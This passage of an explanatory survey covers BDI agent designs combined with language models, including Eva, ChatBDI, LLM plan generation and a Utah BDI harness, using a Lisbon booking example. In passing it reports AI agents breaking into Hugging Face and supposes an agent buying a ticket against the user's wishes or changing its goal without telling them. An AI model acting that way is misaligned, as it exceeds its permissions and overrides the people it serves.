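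In the 2023 paper's main example, a user asks whether there are any covid vaccination centers nearby. Eva infers that the user wants to know which center is nearby, probably wants to go there, and probably wants to do what people normally do there, which is to get vaccinated. Eva therefore names a pharmacy, CVS, and gives the route without being asked.

The user could be asking for a parent, or looking for work as a nurse. Eva attaches a probability to each intention it infers, and if the probability is below 0.6, Eva asks whether the user would like to be vaccinated. Developers can change this threshold, even for individual users. The probability falls with each rule Eva applies and each point where several plans would fit, so it partly measures how long the chain of reasoning was. Eva also multiplies in prior probabilities where it has them. Cohen and Galescu say that reasonable probabilities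 would take a massive effort to collect, so a probability of 0.6 doesn't mean Eva is right 60% of the time.

Once the user says yes, Eva adopts the goal that the user be vaccinated and looks for obstacles. Its description of the action separates preconditions, which the agent can bring about, such as having an appointment, from *applicability conditions*, which it can't change, such as the center having vaccine and the user being eligible. If Eva doesn't know whether an applicability condition holds, it stops working on that part of the plan until it finds out. It asks CVS about the vaccine and then asks the user's age.

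When the user asks why Eva wants to know their age, Eva searches its plan for an answer, starting from the question and moving up toward the goal it serves. "Because I want to know your age" and "because you want to be vaccinated" would both be true, but the user already knows them. Eva therefore picks the lowest goal in the plan that it believes the user doesn't know about, and explains that it has to determine whether the user is eligible. It then asks for the age again, because it still has the goal of knowing it.

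The user is a 45-year-old teacher, and Eva tells them they are eligible. Someone who wants a vaccination may not want Eva to make the appointment, so Eva asks about that before booking anything. The user agrees and requests "Monday the earliest time available". Eva tells them this is 9 am, asks whether to book it, and does so after another yes. The exchange takes 25 turns, including the two with CVS, and the user says yes three times. That may be more than most people want for one appointment, but it leaves little doubt about what the user agreed to.

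### Answers that don't fit in a slot

Most task-oriented dialogue systems of the time were simpler. They sorted a request into one of a fixed set of "intents", such as making a reservation, then filled in the "slots" for that action, such as the date, time and number of people. An intent in this sense is only the name of the requested action, not a condition the result must meet. Cohen and Galescu quote a 2015 definition in which each slot takes either one of a fixed set of values or a marker that the user has no preference or hasn't given a value yet.

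Such a system can ask "What time do you want the reservation?" and handle "7 pm", but people also give answers like "not before 11 am", which rules out some times and leaves the others open. The slot can only hold a specific time. If the system enters 11 am, it records a decision the user never made and loses the information that noon would be fine. If it leaves the slot empty, it has to ask the same question again.

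Eva replaces the slot with something it wants to know, namely a time at which the user wants the appointment. For this it needs to represent that people know things without knowing what they know. Consider a user who knows their own date of birth but not their neighbour's:

```
∃d B(user, own birthday is d)              there is a date that the user

believes to be their birthday

B(user, ∃d neighbour's birthday is d)      the user believes that the neighbour

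has a birthday, on some date
```

Eva has reason to ask the user for a date only in the first case, where the user has a particular one in mind. By default, it assumes that users know what time they want, so it asks. When the user gives a constraint instead, Eva withdraws that assumption and adds the constraint to its goal:

```
before the answer:   find a time t such that
                     the user wants (an appointment at t)

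after the answer:    find a time t such that
                     the user wants (an appointment at t, and t is not before 11 am)
```

The constraint has to go inside the brackets, as part of what the user wants. If it were outside them, it would be only Eva's own belief that the appointment will be after 11, which Eva might revise on finding a free place at 10. Eva can now look for a time that satisfies the constraint and offer it to the user, who can accept or refuse, so the two of them fill the slot together. If the user answers "I don't know" or "ask Mary", Eva doesn't repeat the question, and can ask Mary if it believes she knows.

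The systems in this comparison predate ChatGPT. An LLM agent can understand "not before 11am", but the booking tool it calls may still have only one field for the time. If the harness stores only that field's contents, the constraint is lost, as it would be in a slot. The €600 limit in the Lisbon request is a similar constraint. An agent that replaced it with the €580 it was about to spend couldn't tell later that a €595 trip would also have been acceptable.

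### Keeping a goal only while the user has it

Nothing in the open-minded strategy ties the agent's goal to the user's. Cohen and Levesque's relativised goal can supply the connection if its stated reason is that the user has the goal. Eva's rule for goal adoption does this. In the notation used for persistent goals, with the holder added and r standing for the user's own reason, it reads:

```
if      PG(user, p, r)   and   not PG(Eva, ¬p, ...)
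then    PG(Eva, p, PG(user, p, r))
```

Under this rule, Eva adopts a user's goal p if it has no goal that p be false, and its reason for having p is that the user has it. In Cohen and Galescu's example of a conflict, a user wants to know the secret formula for Coca-Cola. Eva doesn't have to adopt that goal if it has the goal of keeping the formula secret. They say Eva's obligations can also prevent it from adopting a goal, but the rule as printed checks only for conflicting goals. They say they have begun to experiment with rules about what is permitted.

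For the Lisbon agent, p would be the trip. The agent adopts the trip because the user wants it, intends to buy a ticket because it has adopted the trip, and intends to compare fares because it intends to buy a ticket. The agent records each of these reasons. If the user calls off the trip, the agent no longer has a reason for the trip, and therefore none for the ticket or the comparison, so nobody has to search its plans for the ones that depended on the trip.

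An agent may also have two reasons for the same step. If the user wanted the hotel both to attend the conference and to visit a cousin in Lisbon, Eva would store two intentions to book it, one for each reason. Cancelling the conference would remove the first, but the agent would still book the hotel for the visit.

Cohen and Galescu also loosen the original definition. In 1990 the agent could drop a goal once it believed that the reason no longer held. In Eva, it is enough that the agent no longer believes that the reason does hold:

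```
Cohen and Levesque (1990):   B(¬q)      "the user doesn't want this any more"
Eva:                         ¬B(q)      "I can't say that the user still wants this"
```

Suppose the user mentions that the conference may move online, and the agent is no longer sure whether they want to go. The 1990 definition requires the agent to keep arranging the trip until it believes the user has dropped the plan, while Eva's lets it stop as soon as it is in doubt. Eva's definition seems better for an agent that is about to spend someone's money, but a user who was only wondering aloud wouldn't want the agent to give up, so the agent should stop and ask. A designer could arrange this by making the user's wish an applicability condition for payment, which Eva would have to check before going on. But Eva checks only what it doesn't already believe, so something would first have to make it doubt the user's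 earlier yes.

Eva is supposed to hold a goal only as long as it believes that the user still wants it. When it adopts a goal, it records the user's goal as the reason, and when it finds an action impossible, it follows these records and removes the intentions that depended on the action. Cohen and Galescu say that the system can do the same when it learns that the user has dropped a goal. However, their printed main loop removes intentions that Eva has carried out, that have failed or that have become impossible, and has no separate step for goals the user has dropped. Eva's definition, like the original, allows it to drop such a goal but doesn't require it to. The vaccination dialogue doesn't test the rule, because nobody in it changes their mind.

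It may be harder to notice that the user has changed their mind. Cohen and Galescu list eight rules for plan recognition, all of which add goals or intentions to Eva's model of the user rather than remove them. A user who says "my sister is taking me to her clinic on Saturday" has probably stopped wanting the appointment at CVS, but Eva would need another rule to conclude this. Without that conclusion, it would go on believing that the user wanted the appointment, and the link between the two goals would give it no reason to stop. Dropping a goal also doesn't undo actions already taken. If the agent has already bought the ticket when the user calls off the trip, it needs a new goal of getting the money back.

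Eva also inherits a weakness from the 1980 program. Cohen and Galescu usually translate both "want" and "need" as persistent goals. If they translated "I would like a refundable ticket" the same way, Eva would record the refundable ticket as a goal just as firm as the trip. It would then have four goals that it couldn't achieve together, and no record of which one the user might be willing to give up. Ferguson and Allen's distinction between desire and commitment would at least let Eva record the refundable ticket as a desire.

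### Untested performance and handwritten rules

Cohen and Galescu's 2023 paper reports no success rates or user trials. They call a competitive evaluation premature because they wanted only to show that such a system is possible. Many researchers had thought the logic of intention too complex to use in a conversation, but Eva uses it in real time, with speech and an avatar, which answers the objection about speed. A different kind of study would be needed to measure how often Eva infers the wrong goal or how people feel about its questions.

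Eva's speed comes partly from shortcuts, such as planning separately for each part of a goal. Cohen and Galescu say that this ignores the original theory's requirement that the parts be true at the same time, but they think it may not matter much in dialogue, where the system takes one step and then reacts to what it hears. It would matter in the Lisbon case, where a refundable ticket at €510 and two nights at €160 are each within the budget but together exceed it. An agent that planned them separately could buy the ticket before finding out that it couldn't afford the hotel.

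The other drawback is that people have to supply knowledge for each new task. Eva's rules for conversation are meant to work for any task, so developers don't have to script the dialogue. But someone has to describe every action with its preconditions, applicability conditions and effects, state whom it benefits, and write the domain's rules, along with defaults about what users know and what people normally do in various places. The language model also needs examples, which crowd workers helped write by rephrasing clumsy sentences the system had generated. Cohen and Galescu say the most important thing still missing is a tool for entering all these descriptions.

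An error in such a rule carries over into the system's answer. Cohen and Galescu state the eligibility rule three times, and essential workers qualify if they are under 55 in the first version, under 50 in the second and under 45 in the third. The teacher in the example is 45, so Eva is right to offer the appointment under the first two versions. Under the third, Eva should have asked whether the teacher was caring for someone disabled.

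## How have BDI designs been combined with language models?

Eva used a language model only to translate the user's words, and people had to write the rest of Eva's knowledge by hand. Designers have since given language models more to do. In some systems, the model translates between the user and an ordinary BDI program. In others, it writes plans the program lacks, or does the reasoning itself while the harness keeps the beliefs, goals and commitments. These choices affect where part of a user's request can get lost before it becomes the agent's intention.

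### The model as interpreter

ChatBDI lets people chat with BDI programs that run on Jason, the AgentSpeak interpreter. The BDI program chooses the goals and plans, and the language model only translates between the user's sentences and the program's messages. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2025), in *ChatBDI*, sum this up as "think BDI, talk LLM". In their view, language models have no goals or intentions, while BDI programs have both but can't hold a conversation.

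Jason programs exchange messages that consist of a sender, a receiver, a speech act and content. The speech act `tell` gives the receiver a belief, `achieve` gives it a goal, and `askOne` sends it a question. `tellHow` and `askHow` pass plans between agents. The content has to be a logical atom, a name followed by its details, such as `limit(600)`.

Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, in *Let Me Talk to You!*, describe the translation in more detail. An interpreter agent first uses `tellHow` to give every other agent a few extra plans, so that they can list the terms they use and report messages they can't process. Nobody has to edit the agents' original code. Suppose a user then informs an agent called maria of a €255 bid for the flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December. ChatBDI translates the sentence in four steps:

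1. The interpreter asks maria for its terms, which come from its beliefs and from the triggers and contexts of its plans.
2. The interpreter looks for the term closest in meaning to the sentence. It compares them by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. If no term is close enough, it tells the user that it didn't understand.
3. The language model decides which speech act the sentence performs, in this case `tell`.
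4. The language model fills in the closest term with details from the sentence, which gives `bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)`.

In one demonstration, a person joined an auction among software agents and won with a second bid. The agent receiving a bid stores it as a belief, along with its sender. Translating an agent's message into ordinary language is easier than the reverse, because the message already includes its speech act and the language model only has to phrase it. Users can also ask how an agent would handle some event. The interpreter fetches the plan with `askHow`, and the model describes it in ordinary language.

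Gatti and colleagues tested the translation into messages on 229 sentences from ten domains, including booking and banking, using small models running on a laptop. The search found the right term for 82.9% of the sentences. The language models chose the right speech act 63.6% of the time, produced exactly the right content 25.2% of the time, and got both right 17.5% of the time.

These figures are averages over several models and settings. The best model for speech acts got more than 90% right, and the best for content got 45% right. Some of the content errors were just incorrect capital letters or quotation marks, which a clean-up step could fix, and larger models would probably make fewer mistakes. On the other hand, the content test supplied terms with the right name, so a failed search couldn't mislead the model. The speech-act test covered `tell` and two kinds of question but not `achieve`,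 so it doesn't measure how often ChatBDI recognises that a user wants something done.

Even an accurate translator can lose part of a request, because it can use only the agent's terms. If the AgentSpeak program for the Lisbon trip contains only the original booking plan, it has no term for refunds, so "I would like a refundable ticket" will match some other term or none. The plan with the extra condition adds the term `refundable(Ticket)`, but no speech act fits a wish. `tell` would make the agent believe that the ticket is refundable, and `achieve` would make a refundable ticket its goal. A programmer could add a term for the user's preferences, along with plans that use that term, but would have to think of this before the user makes the request.

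ChatBDI has no separate model of the user, who appears to the other agents as one more agent sending messages. A request sent as `achieve` adds a goal, whereas Eva would also record that it has the goal because the user has it. None of the five speech acts withdraws a request. If the user cancels the trip, the agent can receive that information as a new belief, but it will stop booking only if a programmer has written a plan for that event.

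### The model as a writer of plans

An ordinary BDI program drops a goal if it has no plan for it. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues have the program request a plan from a language model instead. They built a prototype in JaKtA, a version of AgentSpeak used within the programming language Kotlin. The programmer can specify when the agent requests a plan, or the agent can request one automatically whenever it has no plan for a goal.

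Their example is an agent on a grid that has to reach its home. It perceives only the neighbouring squares, can move one square at a time, and has no plans. A good response from the model would contain three plans, given here with simplified names:

```
# X is here: nothing to do
+!reach(X) : at(X, here).

# X is on a neighbouring square: step onto it
+!reach(X) : at(X, Dir)
    <- move(Dir).

# X is out of sight: take a random step, then try again
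+!reach(X) : not at(X, _)
    <- ?free_direction(Dir);
       move(Dir);
       !reach(X).
```

The plans work for any object, so the agent can keep them in its library. In the last plan, the model introduced a new subgoal, `free_direction`, for which the agent has no plan. When the agent reaches that step, it prompts the model again and receives a plan for choosing a direction without an obstacle. The agent can build a hierarchy of plans this way.

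The model may invent goals and beliefs, but it can use only actions that a programmer has supplied. For the Lisbon trip, it could plan a journey by train only if those actions included buying train tickets. The model still chooses the order and conditions of the steps.

The prompt contains the goal, the agent's current beliefs and plans, the available actions and an explanation of AgentSpeak. Programmers also explain each term in ordinary language, because the model may misread a bare name such as `obstacle(north)`. Programmers no longer have to foresee every situation, but the agent now depends on the quality of these explanations. The model can take many seconds to write a plan, so Ciatto and colleagues recommend pausing only the intention that needs the plan while the agent continues its other work.

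They tested four models on the grid task, with five runs each, and examined the plans as well as the results.

| Source of the plans | Runs that reached home | Plans per run | Plans that use variables, per run | Misused goals or beliefs per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 of 5 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
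| Reference solution | All | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

A plan that uses variables applies to any object, not only to home. A misuse means using a goal or belief in a way that doesn't fit its description. Ciatto and colleagues also had another language model score the plans against an expert's from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1's plans scored 0.60, and the other models' plans scored less than 0.50.

Higher-quality plans didn't always work better. Every plan from Gemini 2.5 Pro was general and none misused a term, but the agent got home only once. GPT-4.1 misused one goal per run on average and succeeded every time. Five runs on one small task are too few to rank the models, and all four are more than a year old, so the order is weak evidence about current models. The mismatch between quality and success still suggests that a designer should test a generated plan, for example in a simulation, before an agent uses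 it to spend money.

This design represents only the agent's own state, so anything the user wants must already be in the goal when the agent asks for a plan. Generating plans also makes the agent more persistent, because it now drops an intention for lack of a plan only if the model fails to supply one. This helps a user who still wants the trip, but it also makes the agent more likely to keep pursuing the trip after the user has changed their mind.

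### The model inside a BDI harness

In the third kind of design, the language model does most of the reasoning, and BDI supplies the structure of the records around it. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) describe such an agent, built at the University of Utah, in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*. They argue that language models forget commitments and contradict themselves on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would get through 30 steps without an error only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The calculation assumes that nothing catches mistakes along the way, so their harness checks every step. The agent is "self-aware" only in the sense that its prompts explain how the harness will use the model's output.

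One of their test questions asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record pace, when the Moon is at its closest. The agent works through seven phases:

| Phase | What happens | In the Moon example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | The model extracts beliefs and a desire from the user's message | The task requires a ratio; the desire is to find the running time |
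| Formalize | The model turns the desire into an intention with a condition for success | The agent has a belief called `final_answer` |
| Deliberate | The model picks a plan from the library or writes a new one | Look up the pace and the distance, divide, round |
| Execute | The model carries out the steps with a web search, a command line and a file reader | The pace is 20.9 km/h |
| Verify | The harness checks the result of each step, and a failure sends the agent back to planning | The agent has a belief about the pace |
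| Satisfy | The harness checks the intention's condition for success | The agent has a `final_answer` |
| Review | After every few intentions, the model keeps, rewrites or deletes plans | The plan stays in the library for similar questions |

The agent stores two kinds of belief. Some describe the type of problem and help it find a suitable plan, while others hold particular values, such as the distance to the Moon. Lawton and colleagues want the same plan to work equally well for calculating how long Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon and how long a snail would take to cross the Sahara, since both require dividing a distance by a speed. However, their example plan includes a step for retrieving Kipchoge's marathon pace, so the agent would have to rewrite it for the snail.

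The harness has three ways to check a step. The simplest, used for about 90% of the conditions, tests whether the agent now has a belief with the expected name. If that doesn't apply, the model translates the condition into a small logic program. As a last resort, the harness prompts the model to check whether the condition holds. Lawton and colleagues prefer the simple check because it doesn't call the model, which could give a false answer.

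But checking that a belief exists doesn't show that it is correct. In one run, the agent looked up the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and arrived at 0.0003561723 hours, when the expected answer was 17 thousand. Either answer would pass a check that `final_answer` exists. Similarly, if the Lisbon agent's condition were "there is a booking confirmation", a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city would satisfy it. The harness can enforce the user's conditions only if the model has written them into the intention.

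Lawton and colleagues tested the agent on 53 questions from the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, using the small model Qwen3-8B. The agent started with an empty plan library and had three attempts per question. It answered seven correctly (13.2%), six of them on the first attempt. They then gave the 52 plans from this run to a new agent, which had one attempt per question and answered five correctly (9.4%). An agent without those plans also answered five correctly.

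They suggest that results didn't improve because too few of the stored plans matched the questions, but the plans came from a run on the same 53 questions, which makes this explanation less convincing. In one example of better reasoning, the agent used a stored plan to look up the right quantities for the Moon question and answered 16.95, which the exact-match scoring counted as wrong. The most common failure was bad information from web searches, and the agent also tended to search the web when it should have read a file. The harness also caused some failures. When a step stored its result under an unexpected name, later steps could wait forever for a belief the agent already had.

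People answer about 95% of these questions correctly, and early GPT-4 agents with plugins answered about 30% correctly. Lawton and colleagues didn't run Qwen3-8B on the questions without the BDI structure, so neither figure shows what that structure contributes. The test shows that such a loop can run, but not that it makes an agent better at keeping commitments.

The Utah agent turns the user's message directly into its own desire. It can label a belief as coming from the user, which would help it trace the €600 limit back to the request, but it doesn't represent what the user believes or how firmly they want something. It also reads the request only at the start of the loop. Lawton and colleagues plan to add a consistency check before the agent adopts an intention, and points where a person must approve it.

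### BDI as a vocabulary for conversations

Some researchers use the BDI terms to describe a system or to structure a prompt, without building a new control loop. *Conv-BDI* (Walker, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) adds two categories for conversational agents, purpose and guidelines. The purpose is the reason the developers built the system, and it determines which desires the system can have. Guidelines limit how the system may act on those desires, for example by forbidding medical jargon.

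In an example from Walker and colleagues, a patient calls to ask for test results. The assistant believes the results show a serious condition and that the patient has been sensitive in the past. A guideline lets it deliver such news only when a human is involved, so it offers an appointment with the doctor instead. When the patient asks whether it is serious, the assistant doesn't answer. The agent represents facts about the user but doesn't adopt everything the user wants. Walker and colleagues offer Conv-BDI as a way to describe designs and haven't tested whether using it improves them.

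*LUMI Agents*, by Asaf, Guarasci and colleagues, describes a prototype called LUMI that also stores information about its user. In the paper's example, a tutoring agent estimates how well a student has mastered each topic in Java programming. A score of 0.7 in one topic counts partly as "medium" and partly as "high", and the agent weighs these ratings to decide what to recommend next. These are beliefs about what the user knows rather than what the user wants. The only results so far are timings, including two to four minutes to generate a plan.

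In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) provide a more formal vocabulary in the form of an ontology, a set of categories and relations that a program can process. It can link an intention to the desire it fulfils, the beliefs that support it, the plan it specifies and the period during which it is valid. They ran nine tests of whether GPT-4o could detect contradictions, with and without the ontology in the prompt. In two tests, the model found contradictions only with the ontology.

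One of these extra findings was that someone can't buy water filters while at work, which is doubtful, since people can order them online from their desks. Zuppiroli and colleagues call the experiment a proof of feasibility and note that it doesn't separate the effect of the ontology from that of the longer prompt. They also deliberately left out a rule against conflicting intentions so that an agent can have incompatible ones before it commits, though in Bratman's terms those would still be desires.

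Another of their tests shows how easily a request can turn into an intention. A banking app reports that someone named Ghadeh has asked for $250. The model represents this as a belief, which motivates a desire to pay, which leads to an intention to pay. The chain is easy to inspect, but a request for money isn't in itself a reason to want to pay. An agent that handled its user's money would need a further step between the request and the intention.

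### When is a task an intention?

The BDI terms can be applied to almost any LLM agent. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) matches beliefs with memory, desires with goals and constraints, and intentions with active plans and tool calls. This mapping is useful for understanding how a system is organized, but each of the three matches can fail to hold.

| Part of an LLM agent | BDI term | Where the match can fail |
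|---|---|---|
| Memory, including retrieved documents | Beliefs | The agent may store a web page or an old price without taking it to be true |
| Goals and constraints | Desires | An agent may give up one desire for another, but not a safety limit |
| Active plans and tool calls | Intentions | A call may stay in the queue after the reason for it has gone |

Nowaczyk addresses some of these problems by requiring the agent to track where its memories came from, how recent they are and whether they conflict. He also counts a plan as a commitment only if the agent carries it out through validated steps and stops when certain events require it to reconsider.

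In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) reviewed 42 specialised modern systems alongside older cognitive architectures and general agent frameworks. They argue that storing a task in a field isn't enough to make it an intention. The software must also record why the commitment is still active and which events allow the agent to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon it. A to-do list fails this test if the agent can drop an item just because it is missing from the model's latest output.

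The three designs do have rules for ending an intention, but the rules concern the agent's progress rather than the user's wishes:

| Design | Why an intention is active | What ends it | Whose state the design represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBDI | It serves a goal in the BDI program | The plan finishes or fails | The agent's own |
| Plan generation in JaKtA | It serves a goal in the BDI program | The plan finishes or fails, or the model can't supply one | The agent's own |
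| Utah agent | It serves the desire extracted from the message | The condition for success holds, or the agent reaches its limit on planning cycles | The agent's own, with some beliefs labelled as coming from the user |

Fan and Lan also grade how deeply a system implements an older mechanism. A system earns a middle grade if it stores an intention in a labelled record, the second-highest if some event makes the software act on that record without waiting for the model to decide, and the highest if experience changes how it acts later. They give the Utah agent the second-highest grade because its loop controls what happens, but add that it lacks general rules for reconsidering a commitment. These grades are provisional, since only one person assigned them.

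They propose a fuller record for intentions. For the Lisbon trip, it might look like this:

```
goal:             Lisbon for the conference, two nights, at most €600
rationale:        the user asked for this trip
plan:             buy the €420 ticket, then book the hotel
continue while:   the user still wants to go and the prices hold
reconsider when:  the refundable fare drops, or the user sends a message
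authority:        the agent may change the flight, but not the goal
status:           active, nothing paid yet
```

The line on authority reflects another of their distinctions, between changing a method and changing a goal. An agent that runs into trouble should be able to try another method, but not to change its goal without telling the user. Under this record, it could look for another flight if the fare sold out, but it would have to ask before cutting the stay to one night.

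A language model can easily write such a record. Fan and Lan warn that a text field means whatever the model takes it to mean at the next call, so the line "continue while" doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the condition. The harness has to check the prices and stop the payment if they have changed. Fan and Lan haven't yet tested whether this would improve an agent, and they expect it could also go wrong, for example if the agent kept a commitment too long or switched back and forth between methods.

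### Controls before and after commitment

Nowaczyk proposes three controls that could enforce a record like this. An adoption filter determines when a possible goal becomes an intention, for instance after a feasibility check or a person's approval. An execution monitor checks whether circumstances still support the intention. A reconsideration policy sets how often the agent should replan and which signals should trigger replanning. The language model may suggest beliefs and plans, but the software around it controls whether to adopt them.

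He illustrates the approach with an imaginary agent that looks after the electric power systems of a fleet of autonomous vehicles. One vehicle sends an overheating alert. The model generates a possible explanation, that fast charging in warm weather has unbalanced the battery cells, and a plan to fetch more temperature data, run a simulation and reduce the vehicle's power if the risk is too high. Another component checks the explanation against known faults and the plan against the operator's policies. If the simulation confirms the risk, a supervisor component authorises the power reduction, which the agent can reverse, and alerts the operator. If any check fails, the agent takes no action on the vehicle and hands the case to a person.

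For the Lisbon trip, an adoption filter would reject the €670 combination as over the limit and could require the user's approval for a nonrefundable ticket. A monitor would track the two fares and the room rate. The reconsideration policy could make the agent compare the options again just before paying.

The filter can check a plan only against the goals and constraints that the agent has stored. If the model left out the user's wish for a refundable ticket when it first interpreted the message, the €580 trip would meet every stored condition, and an automatic filter would let the agent buy it. A person asked to approve the purchase could still catch the mistake, provided the approval request showed that the ticket was non-refundable.

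## Do language models need real beliefs and intentions for this to work?

A harness can store the line "intention: buy the €420 ticket" whether or not the language model intends anything. Someone who describes an LLM agent in BDI terms may be claiming that the model really has beliefs and intentions, that describing it as if it had them helps to predict its behaviour, or that the system works better if it keeps its records under those names. The last claim can be true even if the model has no beliefs or intentions. For example, the air traffic system OASIS stored its landing order as an intention, and this could be useful without anyone believing that the program had a mind.

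The claim about records holds only if the record controls what the agent does, and in LLM agents it often doesn't.

### Predicting an agent from its beliefs and goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do, and the online introduction *Agents and Philosophy* applies them to LLM agents. Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts from physical laws and the system's starting conditions, and someone taking the *design stance* predicts from its design or purpose. Someone taking the *intentional stance* predicts by attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to the system. For example, people can predict a thermostat by supposing that it "wants" the room at a certain temperature, even if it has no mind.

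Nobody could predict the Lisbon agent by tracing the physics of its computer. A developer who knows that the harness compares prices again before paying can use the design stance to predict its behavior. A user who doesn't know this can still reason that the agent believes the refundable trip is over the limit and wants to stay within the limit, so it will probably buy the cheaper ticket.

Some philosophers think that successful predictions of this kind are all there is to having a mind. On this view, interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain sufficiently complex behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply this view to coding agents, which split a request into subgoals, write out a plan, run tests and try again when something fails. An interpretationist would naturally attribute to such an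 agent beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification and an intention to carry out the plan.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether the agent has a mind, partly because its goals come from the user's prompt and partly because small changes in wording can greatly change its behaviour. They suggest that each session might count as a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals. That may justify saying the agent has a mind, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the agent will do with a slightly different request.

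The philosopher Tom Cochrane focuses more on where the goals come from. In *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026), he argues that an agent's subgoals mean nothing apart from the aims humans set, just as running past a defender means nothing without the aim of scoring. If he is right, LLM agents have no goals of their own. This isn't a problem for a booking assistant, which is supposed to take its goals from the user.

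These questions reached a wider public in the summer of 2026, after agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the break-in as a drama about three successive bot "civilizations", which critics found fanciful. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke defended describing agents in human terms on practical grounds. Models learn from human text and developers train them to have a personality, so he argued that treating them as human-like predicts their behavior much better than treating them as statistical text generators.

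Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, accepts that it can be useful to ask what a model is trying to do. He objects to making this the only question in policy, because it leaves out the decisions of the people who built the system and so moves accountability from the company to the machine. Governments then regulate the product rather than the company. He also rejects the opposite extreme, because designers don't control every output, and text that runs code has effects in the world whether or not there is any intention behind it.

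His evidence that the AI industry rejects design explanations outright is weak, because it rests mainly on one former Anthropic researcher's interviews and the slogan that models are "grown, not built". The point about accountability still holds even if few people take that view. If the Lisbon agent buys the non-refundable ticket against the user's wishes, the explanation "it cared more about the price" may correctly predict that it will do the same next time. But that explanation leaves out that the harness stored the €600 limit and dropped the wish for a refundable ticket, which is the fault a developer can fix and should answer for.

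In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) take a middle position on whether language models have understanding and agency. They reject the argument that a model can do nothing but predict words because it was trained to predict words. In their view, this confuses the process that shaped a system with the full range of what it can do. But they don't take fluent answers as proof of understanding either, since a model can get the right answer by recognising a familiar pattern. They want evidence from careful experiments and from inside the network. They think LLM agents may have a limited form of agency but are still closer to passive tools than to actors that initiate things themselves.

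### What the network represents

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gave an early argument for why a network might represent beliefs and goals at all. People wrote the text that models learn from, and they wrote it with particular beliefs and for particular purposes. Andreas describes this process with Bratman's three categories:

```
(B, D) ~ p(B, D)       a writer has beliefs B and desires D
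I      ~ p(I | B, D)   and so intends to communicate something
U      ~ p(U | I)      and writes the text U
```

A model is given only the text U, but inferring what sort of writer produced it helps predict how it continues. Andreas therefore claims that models sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the text the models generate.

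Andreas illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles with no author labels. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set the starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89% of the network's output matched that type's beliefs. The network could therefore write as an author with consistent beliefs, even though it had no consistent beliefs of its own.

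The evidence from real models was narrower. In one study that Andreas cites, researchers edited a model's representation of a beaker from full to empty, and the model stopped generating instructions to pour it out. In another, a prompt that described a careful, truthful professor raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%. Andreas acknowledges that such experiments show only limited representations useful for specific tasks, not general representations of belief or desire.

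Andreas's argument gives some reason to expect that a model can represent what a user wants, because the user wrote the request, but no reason to expect the model to stick to a plan of its own. An agent's input also includes web pages, error messages and its own earlier notes, and on his account any of these may influence which writer the model imitates next.

Later work supports the general idea better than it supports the claim about beliefs. Researchers trained a model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein report that a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, identified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers changed the network's record of a square, its next move was legal on the altered board. The network therefore both contained this information and used it, as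 Millière and Buckner require of a representation. But they add that the network seems to rely on many local rules that sometimes conflict, and there is no evidence that it uses its record of the board to plan ahead.

Finding beliefs is harder. Millière and Buckner describe four tests that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for a belief-like state: it should track the truth, be consistent, be readable in the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does. Existing methods don't meet this standard. Probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, so they had probably detected something that is only correlated with truth. The probes' failure doesn't prove that the models have no beliefs. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, conclude that attempts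 to find beliefs, desires or intentions inside a model are too fragile, and want to ground them in behaviour.

Developers can't yet reliably check an agent's intention by looking inside the network. They can instead compare the agent's stated plan with what it then does.

### Do agents carry out their stated plans?

An AgentSpeak interpreter takes the next action from the plan on the stack. When an LLM agent's context contains the sentence "I intend to book the €420 ticket", that sentence influences the next action, but so does everything else in the context.

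In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) measured how closely four language models followed a plan in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for fixing software bugs. The standard instructions set out a plan with four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. They also tested runs with the plan removed, changed or repeated partway through. They scored each run on whether it covered the phases, kept them in order and avoided other activities.

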